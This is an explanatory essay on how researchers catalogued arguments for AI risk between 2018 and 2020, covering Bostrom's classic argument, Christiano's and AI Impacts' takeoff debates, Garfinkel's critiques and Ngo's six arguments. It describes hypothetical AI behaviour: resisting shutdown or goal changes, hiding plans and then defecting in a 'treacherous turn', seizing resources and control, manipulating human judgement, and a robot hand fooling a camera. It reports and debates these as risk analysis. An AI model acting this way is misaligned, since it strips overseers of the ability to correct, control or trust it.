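# How researchers catalogued the changing arguments for AI risk, 2018–2020

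## The argument the inventories started from

Arguments for AI risk are the reasons people give for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence could do humanity lasting harm. The worst such harm is an existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Between late 2018 and mid-2020, a handful of researchers wrote inventories of these arguments, listing or mapping them in posts, talks and reviews. The researchers reported that one early argument, which had dominated the discussion for years, was giving way to several separate ones.

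In the early, "classic" argument for AI risk, a single AI system with the wrong goal rapidly outgrows every other system and takes control of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, developed the argument in essays from the 2000s onwards. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book-length version, *Superintelligence* (2014). Little else was in print. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the talk that began the inventories, Garfinkel (2018) listed only Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a few shorter pieces that made much the same argument.

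### The classic argument in five steps

1. People build a system that reaches human level. Researchers usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person. Bostrom's worry about what comes next rests on a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans owe that position to a few mental abilities that other animals lack, and a machine that surpassed those abilities could put humans in the gorillas' place.

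2. The system improves very fast. AI research is itself intellectual work, so a system at human level can do it, and each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good named this loop the intelligence explosion. The passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is the takeoff. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

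3. The system gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised the reasoning. Leading technology projects have typically run a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. Over a takeoff of decades such a lead means little, but if takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before the runner-up has begun. Even a rival that starts in time may be far behind at the moment that counts, because growth is accelerating.

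4. The system pursues a goal that does not match human values. High intelligence does not prevent this, according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Nor does a harmless-sounding goal make the system harmless. By what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, most goals give an agent reasons to protect itself and to gather resources and power, and humans hold resources and might interfere.

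5. Nobody can correct the system. While it is weak, a misaligned system does best by behaving well, since its makers could otherwise switch it off or change its goal. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If it happens, the makers learn of their mistake only when they can no longer fix it.

Garfinkel retold the standard illustration. A factory owner receives a superintelligent machine with a slot for entering a goal, and types in "maximize paperclip production". The machine works out that the best plan is to take over the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and it is too capable for anyone to stop.

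The two theses about goals had exact statements and more qualifications than the illustration suggests. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary by the philosopher John Danaher, explains the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals and holds, for example, that an agent of any intelligence could in principle have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

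One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom replied that if David Hume was correct that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, moral knowledge would change nothing without a matching desire. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argued, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom did add that a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. The classic argument requires both that the thesis is true and that the alignment problem, getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend, is hard.

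Instrumental convergence is likewise a claim about tendencies. An agent whose goal extends into the future will usually achieve more of that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival. It will also achieve more if it still has the same goal later, so it has a reason to resist having its goal rewritten. Bostrom listed exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal so that trading partners will trust it. But the general pattern explains why the fifth step follows naturally from the fourth, because correction threatens the system's goal.

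The speed of the takeoff needed an argument of its own. Bostrom treated it as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists further improvement. At first human engineers supply the effort. Past some point the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows with the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the equation gives infinite intelligence in finite time, though in practice growth would stop at some physical limit. None of this establishes how recalcitrance will change. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter, found the case for a faster takeoff weak. They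 thought spare hardware and unread text could each give a one-off boost, but the rest of the case depended on a huge increase in optimisation power.

Much of the argument depends on that increase. In a slow takeoff, rivals have time to catch up, and engineers have time to find and fix bad goals in weaker systems. Tom Adamczewski traced this dependence in detail in 2019.

### The objections of February 2018

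Doubts about a sudden takeoff predated 2018. The economist Robin Hanson had debated Yudkowsky on the subject a decade earlier, drawing on his nine years as an AI researcher to argue that no single choice of architecture made a huge difference. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised another objection in Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better tool earns more by selling it than by hoarding it. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and even then would have only a modest share of world output.

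Another participant answered that a system would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal, or if it could outmatch a well-chosen part of the world, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought a suddenly rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft on that scale. Both agreed that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability would change the outcome, so the dispute came back to whether such a jump was likely.

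Christiano took up that question in the essay "Takeoff speeds", dated 24 February 2018. It argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had already changed, and no single project would start far ahead. Christiano thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

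"Slow" is ambiguous, so Christiano proposed a measure, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Output now grows at roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. A slow takeoff in this sense would therefore be an economic upheaval, and it could finish within a few years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

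*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1 to 100. This takes the total from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output pushes the increase past a doubling. Even an AI sector that triples annually therefore just about counts as a slow takeoff.

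AI Impacts checked historical estimates of world output, which reach back into prehistory, for cases that failed Christiano's test. It found two apparent failures: a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The industrial revolution was not among them. The early figures are sparse, and two prehistoric doublings are a weak basis for estimating odds in either direction.

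Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a small group that researches questions about the future of AI, had taken up the same project at the same time. The group published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) on 23 February, a day before Christiano's essay. The page is about discontinuities, which are jumps in ability far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measured a jump by the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain. Chess programs, for instance, made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare on any measure that people were trying to improve. The group had verified about five, among them nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and was still looking for more.

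Starting from that low base rate, the page goes through eleven reasons why AGI might be different, each with a counterargument and a note on what would change the group's mind. One reason is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could become millions of AGIs overnight. But this is true of every program. A new audio player spreads to many machines without any leap in the quality of audio players, because it replaces one that was slightly worse. Another reason is that smooth technical progress can cross a threshold beyond which a product is suddenly worth far more. AI Impacts replied with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would anticipate this gain and spend heavily to reach that speed early, so the cost of the leap in speed would offset most of the leap in value.

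AI Impacts' reply to the intelligence explosion is the least developed on its page, although much of the classic argument depends on such an explosion. The group observed that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a special reason. It knew of no such reason but acknowledged that some probably existed. It also conceded that an explosion is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look like one from outside. A low base rate for discontinuities is therefore little evidence about whether progress could be continuous but very fast, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* later built its case around the distinction between the two.

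In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that none of the collected arguments seemed compelling to her, but that she was "probably missing things", because many people who had thought hard about the matter expected a sudden local takeoff. She also thought that AI could take over the world without any jump, though this was less likely.

Christiano and Grace both had to address an argument based on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are separated by a small step in evolutionary time, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. If AI progress includes a similar step, a slightly worse AGI may be nearly useless. Christiano and Grace gave much the same answer. They argued that natural selection was never selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, so the ability appeared late and almost as a side effect, whereas AI companies will be aiming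 for usefulness all along.

MIRI published no full reply at the time, though according to a comment in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, this did not mean it agreed. Yudkowsky later disputed the second premise in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that a precursor with 95% of the ideas behind a technology need not have even 10% of its effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He also argued that some thresholds depend on the world outside the AI. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans has reason to wait, but it has reason to strike once it can hide all of them. Yudkowsky took the chimpanzee example to show that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once, whatever natural selection was selecting for.

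Yudkowsky also rejected the measure. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until the world ended abruptly, in which case economic statistics would give no warning. The two sides did disagree about what would come before dangerous AI. Christiano expected moderately general AI systems to be very valuable and widely used first, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why that had to happen.

### Who was arguing, and what depended on it

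The people who made and examined the classic argument formed a small circle. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Garfinkel and Adamczewski also worked. MIRI hosted the 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence*, and Grace ran it. In her invitation, *Superintelligence reading group*, she asked effective altruists whether AI risk deserved the attention they gave it. Effective altruists try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good, and their movement supplied much of the audience and funding for these arguments. The best-developed objections to the classic argument thus came from people who took AI risk seriously and had studied the argument for years.

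According to Garfinkel, about 5% of grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the largest funder in the field, went to risks from AI in 2018, and probably fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety or governance with a focus on the very long term. Careers were shifting towards AI faster than funding was. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism often presented AI as an especially promising field, and quite a few people had changed jobs or were thinking about it. In August 2018, 80,000 Hours published a long interview, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Grace, Wiblin and Harris, 2018), and mentioned that AI Impacts was hiring.

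Garfinkel told his audience that how large a share of its resources the movement should commit to AI depended on how strong the arguments were. The kind of work it should do also depended on them. If one project will race ahead of everyone, the technical details have to be right in advance and few people besides that project's staff will matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that if change comes through many systems over several years, it makes more sense to build up the capacity to steer governments and companies. Someone choosing between a doctorate in machine learning and a job in policy therefore had a practical reason to want the arguments sorted out.

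The inventories appeared in this order:

- October 2018: Ben Garfinkel asks, in a talk at a London conference of effective altruists, how good the published case is.
- January 2019: Richard Ngo separates six arguments for working on AI safety.
- February 2019: Tom Adamczewski writes an account of the premises that newer arguments had dropped, and publishes it later that year.
- March 2019: Wei Dai starts an open list of sources of AI risk.
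- August 2019: Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah publish a diagram of the hypotheses on which researchers disagree.
- January 2020: Rohin Shah reviews two years of writing on AI alignment.
- July 2020: Garfinkel returns to the classic argument in a long interview with 80,000 Hours.

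## Ben Garfinkel's call to re-examine the case, 2018 and 2020

Ben Garfinkel took up AI after reading *Superintelligence*, whose argument convinced him at the time. By October 2018 he had doubts, and he told the audience at his London talk that month that the published arguments were not decisive.

### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel began with what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument, which has three premises:

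1. The future matters most, so an action that affects many later generations probably matters more than one that affects only people alive today.
2. Technology will probably make the far future very different from the present, just as it has transformed the world over the past thousand years.
3. AI stands out among the technologies likely to cause the largest changes.

Garfinkel largely accepted the premises of the argument that working on AI is a very good way to influence the long-run future, but he did not think the conclusion followed. A technology can be hugely important without giving anyone leverage over its long-run effects. Someone has leverage over an outcome if it could go one way or the other, if it will last once settled, and if they can tell in advance which way is better. Electricity, the steam engine and the wheel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to say what anyone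 involved at the start could have done to make them turn out better centuries later. An Englishman in 1780 might have known that industry was about to change everything and still have had no idea how to make it go well for people today.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer thread from July 2020, Garfinkel explained why farming spread even though some evidence suggests people often preferred hunting and gathering. No community could control the others or make binding agreements with them, so if farming gave one group an advantage, its neighbours had to adopt it or fall behind. AI might be different if one community became far more powerful than all the rest, or if people handed decisions to machines whose values stayed fixed.

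A reader named Elliot argued that the comparison with farming and industry gets weaker the faster the takeoff is, because anyone who shaped an AI more powerful than the rest of the world would have an enormous effect on the future. Garfinkel agreed. So if the classic argument is right, it provides the leverage that the "big deal" argument lacks, and doubts about a sudden takeoff weaken both arguments.

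### Instability, lock-in and accidents

The talk then gave three more specific reasons for working on AI. One was instability, the worry that AI could cause a war or collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Countries will compete for the military and economic benefits of AI, and the balance of power may shift quickly. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel described one way AI could cause instability. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that its weapons would survive a first strike. AI that could locate missiles, or underwater drones that could follow submarines, would undermine that belief.

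Garfinkel found such worries plausible and badly under-researched, but had two reservations. The first was that nobody had done enough work to show that AI would be destabilising at all. The second was that even a mid-sized war might not matter enough to someone concerned with the very long run, a perspective he admitted was "somewhat callous". He later told Lempel and colleagues that hypersonic missiles might be just as destabilising over the next couple of decades, and that military technology had arguably never been the main influence on the risk of war.

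The second reason was lock-in, where a decision becomes permanent or nearly so. The design of the US Constitution still shapes politics more than two centuries later, and choices about how to design or govern AI might last longer still, especially once software does the work of institutions. Garfinkel replied that some religions have lasted for thousands of years, but he could find few other choices that had lasted even for hundreds. It is also hard to know what to lock in, since a rule that works well now may work badly in a very different world. He did not expect any irreversible decisions about AI soon, and he saw little chance that people today could shape a handover of control to machines if it happened gradually over a thousand years.

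The third reason was accidents, which included the classic argument. AI systems already do things their designers did not intend, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known paper by Dario Amodei and others, had described the engineering problems. If future systems have far more power, their failures might be bad enough to derail civilisation. Garfinkel thought the existing writing supported this only weakly. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that now dominates AI, and it relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power". Many AI researchers who came across a summary of the argument found it implausible. Garfinkel thought their reaction should carry some weight, although hardly any of them had written a detailed rebuttal.

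He also thought the paperclip story had the order of events wrong, because in it the machine is superintelligent before anyone gives it a goal. In machine learning, engineers usually start with a goal or some form of feedback, and the system becomes capable as it trains. The story also assumes that human wishes are too subtle for a machine to learn because nobody can write them down precisely. But engineers have trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters, and nobody can write down precisely how to do those things either.

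### Justification drift

Garfinkel ended by warning of what he called "justification drift" in the community, where interest in AI stays constant while the reasons given for it change. He compared it to a car's "check engine" light, because people who lose their original reason for a belief but keep the belief and find a new reason may be looking for arguments to support something they already want to believe.

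He thought effective altruists were at risk of this for several reasons. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Little would correct any mistakes the community made, because sceptical experts rarely engaged with the arguments in detail, non-experts were afraid of sounding ignorant, and nobody can check a prediction about the far future for a very long time.

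When an audience member asked whether he had seen any drift, Garfinkel gave himself as an example. He had started out worried mainly about accidents and now gave relatively more weight to instability. He had also spoken to technical researchers who used to worry about an intelligence explosion and now defended their concern about accidents in ways that did not depend on one. He thought his own change of emphasis might have been sensible, but he still counted it as something of a warning sign. Drift may be a reason to check the arguments even if it isn't evidence against their conclusion.

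### The brain in a box

The 2020 interview was a check of this kind. Garfinkel focused on the classic argument because *Superintelligence* spent more than a hundred pages on it, it had been the most influential, and it had persuaded him. He first objected to a scenario he called the "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI systems stay narrow for years and have little effect on the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system with roughly human abilities in all areas.

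Garfinkel distinguished this jump from the intelligence explosion supposed to follow it. He told Lempel and colleagues that writers had discussed the explosion at length but had mostly taken the earlier jump for granted. He found nothing in *Superintelligence* that directly argued for the jump over a more gradual path.

Garfinkel sketched such a path, which he called "smooth expansion". In this scenario, AI systems can do more human tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems would already exist. Garfinkel also mentioned his colleague Eric Drexler's argument in "Reframing Superintelligence" that specialised systems may keep outperforming general ones, so that very general systems never play a large role. Garfinkel thought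 the most likely outcome was some messy mixture that is hard to describe in advance.

If progress is gradual, people have more warning. Weak systems should show dangerous tendencies before strong ones do, engineers can learn by trial and error, and they can use earlier AI systems to help test later ones. Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic argument below 10%, a number he called somewhat made up. But he gave at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he thought there was less than a 5% chance that the shift would take two years or less.

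Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview, asked why narrow systems that were good at programming AI would not quickly produce a human-level one. Garfinkel answered that science is not a single task. A chip manufacturer's staff do many different jobs, and AI would probably take these over a few at a time. Soren, who gave two presentations on the interview to an online reading group, complained in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI* that Garfinkel had talked about science in general when the question was about programming AI. Lempel agreed that he should have pressed the point. Writing better software does not require building a factory, so the chip example may understate how quickly AI research could speed up.

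Soren also objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Garfinkel had made partly the same complaint about the brain in a box, an assumption he thought nobody had properly defended.

Elliot thought that even a small jump might be enough. An AGI managing many narrow AI tools could be much more powerful than people managing the same tools, and a lead of a few months might let it get far ahead. Garfinkel replied that AI would take over managing such tools gradually too, though he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get far ahead. He agreed with Elliot that several badly misaligned AGIs would be an existential risk even if none dominated, because humans could not count on them to keep each other in check, just as gorillas cannot count on warring human groups to protect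 them. He thought the main benefit of gradual progress was the chance to notice and fix mistakes.

### Goals and capabilities

Garfinkel's second objection was to the idea of a deadline. In some versions of the classic argument, AI becomes more capable on its own schedule while a separate group of researchers tries to work out how to give it the right goals, and disaster follows if they are too late. Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can in principle vary independently, but he argued that this does not mean engineers develop them separately.

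His simplest example was a thermostat. A metal strip expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes it reasonable to describe the device as trying to keep the room at a steady temperature, and it also enables the device to do so.

Garfinkel's more important example was a house-cleaning robot, trained in simulation and rewarded for reducing the amount of dust. The robot will tear open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside and throw away valuable objects that are dusty. Its engineers can add more conditions, but they will struggle to write code that separates rubbish from everything else in a house. To make a robot that anyone would want, they need it to learn what people prefer, for instance from human feedback or by watching someone clean. Many alignment researchers work on methods like these. Garfinkel concluded that engineers would notice the dust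 problem before the robot had learned to use a door handle, and that a lack of alignment techniques would hold back useful products as well as safe ones.

Garfinkel acknowledged that some tasks are harder to judge. For example, the faults in an AI system's plan for a city might take years to show. Alignment techniques could then reach what he called an "unhappy valley", good enough to produce a system that seems to be doing the job but not good enough to make it safe. Elliot thought this was the classic worry all along, since a system might look perfectly aligned in training and reveal a slight error in its goals only after taking over. Garfinkel replied that two things would have to go wrong. Promising techniques for learning human preferences would have to produce a system willing to kill everyone, and people would have to be unable to notice the problem until such a system existed. He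 doubted both, but his doubt about the second depended on progress being gradual.

Another commenter argued that entanglement could make things worse. If goals and capabilities develop together, developers might know exactly which goals they want but be able to build powerful systems only with the wrong ones, which would bring back the deadline. The commenter also thought that GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had recently released, seemed more like a case where capability comes first and goals come later.

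Garfinkel replied that training had given GPT-3 both a goal, to produce text that would not look out of place on the internet, and the ability to achieve it. Getting it to write better novels than people would mean changing both. He conceded the general point about packages of goals and abilities but was not very worried by it, because no sane developer would knowingly release a system that would kill its maker. The exceptions were governments that might build one as a doomsday weapon and groups that wanted to destroy the world, and he thought neither very likely.

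A different comment exposes a weakness in the cleaning example. The person who buys the robot also owns the sofa, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to protect the sofa. Many AI systems are different. A company that runs a recommendation algorithm or an automated trading system may make more money if the system ignores the interests of users or other investors. Commercial pressure only pushes a company to get right the goals it cares about.

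### The aeroplane windows

The third objection concerned instrumental convergence. Garfinkel thought some writers moved too quickly from "most possible goals would lead a very capable system to do terrible things" to "we will probably build a system that does terrible things". He showed Lempel and colleagues what was wrong with the inference by applying it to aeroplanes. If an aeroplane has ten windows, and each could be open or closed, at least one is open in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Yet it would be silly to predict that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open, because engineers do not choose designs at random.

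A technology's safety depends on whether the process that produces it tends to lead to safe designs. Garfinkel thought AI development probably did, because engineers would notice problems early and could not build useful systems without getting the goals roughly right. He added, while stressing that he was no expert, that small changes to a neural network usually cause small changes in its behaviour. A system that narrowly missed the intended goal would therefore probably not be murderous.

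Elliot argued that a system willing to gather power is more effective than one that is not. If many groups are competing, the first to build a power-seeking AI may therefore gain a huge advantage, whereas an airline gains nothing from an aeroplane with an open window.

A commenter named Ofer responded to Garfinkel's complaint that the classic argument is hard to relate to modern machine learning. Ofer thought that systems trained with deep reinforcement learning to maximise a total reward over time fitted Bostrom's description of an agent perfectly. Garfinkel agreed that instrumental convergence applies to these systems but said that it "at most weakly suggests existential doom" without further premises.

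They tested this on the example of Facebook's news feed, supposing that an algorithm of this kind chooses the posts. Garfinkel argued that if the algorithm is rewarded for the length of each visit, it has no long-term goal and little reason to manipulate the outside world. Ofer replied that Facebook would not want an algorithm focused on such a short period. A post that starts a furious argument might keep a user on the site for hours and then drive them away for months, so the company has a reason to reward the algorithm for results over a much longer period, which would make long-term scheming more useful.

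Garfinkel later clarified in the thread that he did not think the orthogonality or instrumental convergence theses were false. He thought the mistake was treating them as almost enough on their own to show that the risk is high. People continued to argue from the proportion of possible designs, and a later memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, criticizes these arguments under the name "counting arguments".

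### The treacherous turn

Garfinkel also discussed a newer argument about inner misalignment, in which training produces a system whose goals differ from the objective it was trained on. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had recently set it out under the name "mesa-optimisation", with human evolution as the main analogy. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up with many other goals, and some people use birth control. Garfinkel said he did not fully understand the argument. He suggested that the mismatch might disappear with enough training in enough different environments, and that if it did not, people would notice it before it became catastrophic.

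The treacherous turn is a reply to that last point, since people would have nothing to notice if a system hid its goals. Garfinkel answered that deception is a skill, and systems will probably be bad at it before they are good at it. Even if 90% of attempts at deception succeeded, there would be plenty of failures in a world with millions of AI systems. He observed that children lie all the time and often get caught. He also told Lempel and colleagues that the treacherous turn explains why tests might fail to reveal a dangerous system, but not why anyone would have built one.

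His example of early deception was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding the object when it was not. This only loosely resembles a treacherous turn, because the hand had found a trick that earned it a reward, and there is no sign that it was hiding a goal to pursue later.

Ofer replied that a sufficiently intelligent system will avoid doing anything both unacceptable and conspicuous for as long as people can switch it off. It therefore matters whether systems do something alarming before they are intelligent enough to avoid it, and Ofer did not think anyone could be very confident either way. Garfinkel accepted that his answer becomes weaker the more sudden progress is. The same is true of much of his case, since his confidence that engineers will catch bad goals early also relies on gradual progress.

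### A proof with gaps

Garfinkel compared the classic argument to a published mathematical proof in which a reader finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to repair the proof, but the reader should not treat the matter as settled. He was still concerned about accidents, mostly on the simpler grounds that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will probably be extremely powerful, and the danger may grow with their power.

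Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold since he first read *Superintelligence*. In the thread, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, which he thought was low compared with the estimates of others in the field. One commenter largely agreed with his criticisms but argued for a higher starting point, because AI resembles a new intelligent species as well as a new technology. New technologies have not so far caused existential catastrophes, the commenter reasoned, but humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction.

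Garfinkel was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, including Christiano's account of how things could go wrong gradually, but thought people had barely developed them. Many consisted of "a couple of blog posts". Hanson had criticised Christiano's account and Christiano had replied, but the exchange had then fizzled out. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that if the whole case depended on posts like these, he would not feel comfortable telling people to spend millions of dollars or change careers because of it.

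Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected to the suggestion in Garfinkel's slides that the problems with the classic argument had gone unnoticed until recently. Dai had been pointing out flaws in the argument for years, while remaining pessimistic about AI for other reasons. Garfinkel said he had not meant to imply that the problems were newly noticed, and gave Hanson and Grace as examples of earlier critics.

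Garfinkel still supported work on AI. In his talk, he had said that no cause offers a sure way to improve the long-run future, so a field with plausible ways to do so and very few people in it was still among the best options. He also believed that the makers of the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had spent more on producing and marketing it than anyone had ever spent on AI safety and governance research aimed at the long term. He thought a machine learning researcher who cared about the long term should seriously consider alignment, but he would not encourage someone drawn to biology and pandemic prevention to switch to AI based on the current arguments.

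Garfinkel most wanted more people to write down why they were worried about AI. When he asked people for their reasons, he got quite different answers, many of them unpublished. He recommended Richard Ngo's attempt to sort the answers out, posted in January 2019.

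## Richard Ngo's six arguments, January 2019

Richard Ngo had noticed the same variety of reasons as Garfinkel. In early January 2019 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Gronlund (2019) explained in *Beneficial AGI 2019* that the organisers wanted to look beyond near-term AI to AGI, and to ask both how to design it well and how to reduce its risks. Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer to the field, had assumed that the different worries he heard about AI were versions of one idea, but the people he met at the conference changed his mind.

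*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 23 January 2019) listed six arguments, roughly from the most specific to the most general. Ngo called them distinct because a person could believe any one without believing any of the others. He added that his division was subjective, that the arguments overlapped a good deal, and that he did not necessarily endorse them.

If the six arguments are independent, refuting one leaves the other five as strong as before, but if several share a premise, a good objection to that premise weakens all of them.

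### Three arguments about AI with the wrong goals

Ngo's first argument, "maximisers are dangerous", was his version of the classic argument, which he credited to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. One of its premises is that a superintelligence will behave like a maximiser of expected utility, since an agent that does anything else can seem irrational. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

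But nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values, and a system that maximised any other function would seize control and build a future containing very little that people value. Ngo gave two reasons for expecting this. One was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide to what people want once someone optimises hard for it. The other was that human values are complex and fragile, so leaving out a small part could spoil the whole. The system would also redesign itself or run on more hardware, and so improve too quickly for anyone to correct it. Ngo noted that Drexler and Rohin Shah had disputed the premise about utility, and that Hanson and Christiano had disputed the one about speed.

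The second argument, the "target loading problem", was that even if someone wrote down exactly what people want, engineers would still not know, in theory as well as in practice, how to build a superintelligent agent that tried to achieve it. Ngo's main illustration was human evolution, which researchers also used as an analogy for inner misalignment. Engineers can reward a neural network on only a finite number of examples, and the network may extend the pattern to new cases in ways no human would.

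Researchers were already discussing a narrower worry, the "inner optimiser problem", in which the trained system searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Ngo preferred the broader version because it did not require defining an optimiser. He thanked Nate Soares of MIRI for explaining the distinction.

The third was the "prosaic alignment problem", which Ngo took from an essay Christiano had written in 2016. Prosaic AGI can do what humans do but requires no breakthrough in understanding how intelligence works. Christiano thought there was a better than 10% chance that people would build it. In Ngo's retelling, such systems soon run the largest corporations, earn most of the money and have enough political influence to prevent limits on their use. A company or country that slows down to align its AI more carefully loses out to those that don't. Eventually the systems' decisions become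 too complex for people to understand, and nobody can correct the remaining differences between the systems' values and human ones. AIs that do not prioritise human values end up with most of the resources of the far future.

Christiano's own example was an automated organisation trained to maximise profit. It might make cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also influence government policy or extort money. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and the reward it was trained on, and the public would probably benefit while the law could still restrain it. Christiano worried that such organisations would outgrow both the shareholders' control and the law's. He thought people could probably cope by agreeing to use only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone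 else.

Ngo added that even if each AI were perfectly aligned with its own user, the users would still want different things, so their AIs might compete or fight.

### The human safety problem

The fourth argument assumes that the problems in the first three have been solved and an AI does carry out somebody's values. Ngo took it from Wei Dai, who had argued that humans are not "safe" either. If nobody could be trusted with absolute power over the long term, building an AI that faithfully serves even a very altruistic person is not enough.

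The familiar version of the argument is that power corrupts and that people's morality is closely tied to how they want to appear to others. In the version Ngo thought was stronger, people behave more or less like rational agents with stable values in everyday life, but not in extreme situations, such as an extraordinarily addictive experience or a very strange moral dilemma. He thought that if his own brain ran for a billion years, his values would very likely drift into something he would now reject, yet a good future requires somebody's values to stay acceptable for that long. A commenter suggested restarting the brain from a stored copy every 30 days, but agreed that even the wisest group would probably make terrible choices in some situations.

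Dai had reached the problem by comparing people with machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. An adversary can also design inputs, called adversarial examples, that make them fail. Human moral instincts likewise developed in a narrow range of circumstances. As an example of an unfamiliar situation, Dai described a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. It is unclear whether it is all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if the player never plans to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies. Leaving the game running is not a safe answer either, because it might waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

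Dai argued that an AI sincerely trying to help could make matters worse. In searching for what people most want, it might in effect be searching for whatever best fools their judgement, such as a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AIs might manipulate people deliberately, on behalf of their own users. Dai expected manipulation to be easier than defending against it, because an AI can easily check whether its target has adopted a new value, while a defending AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

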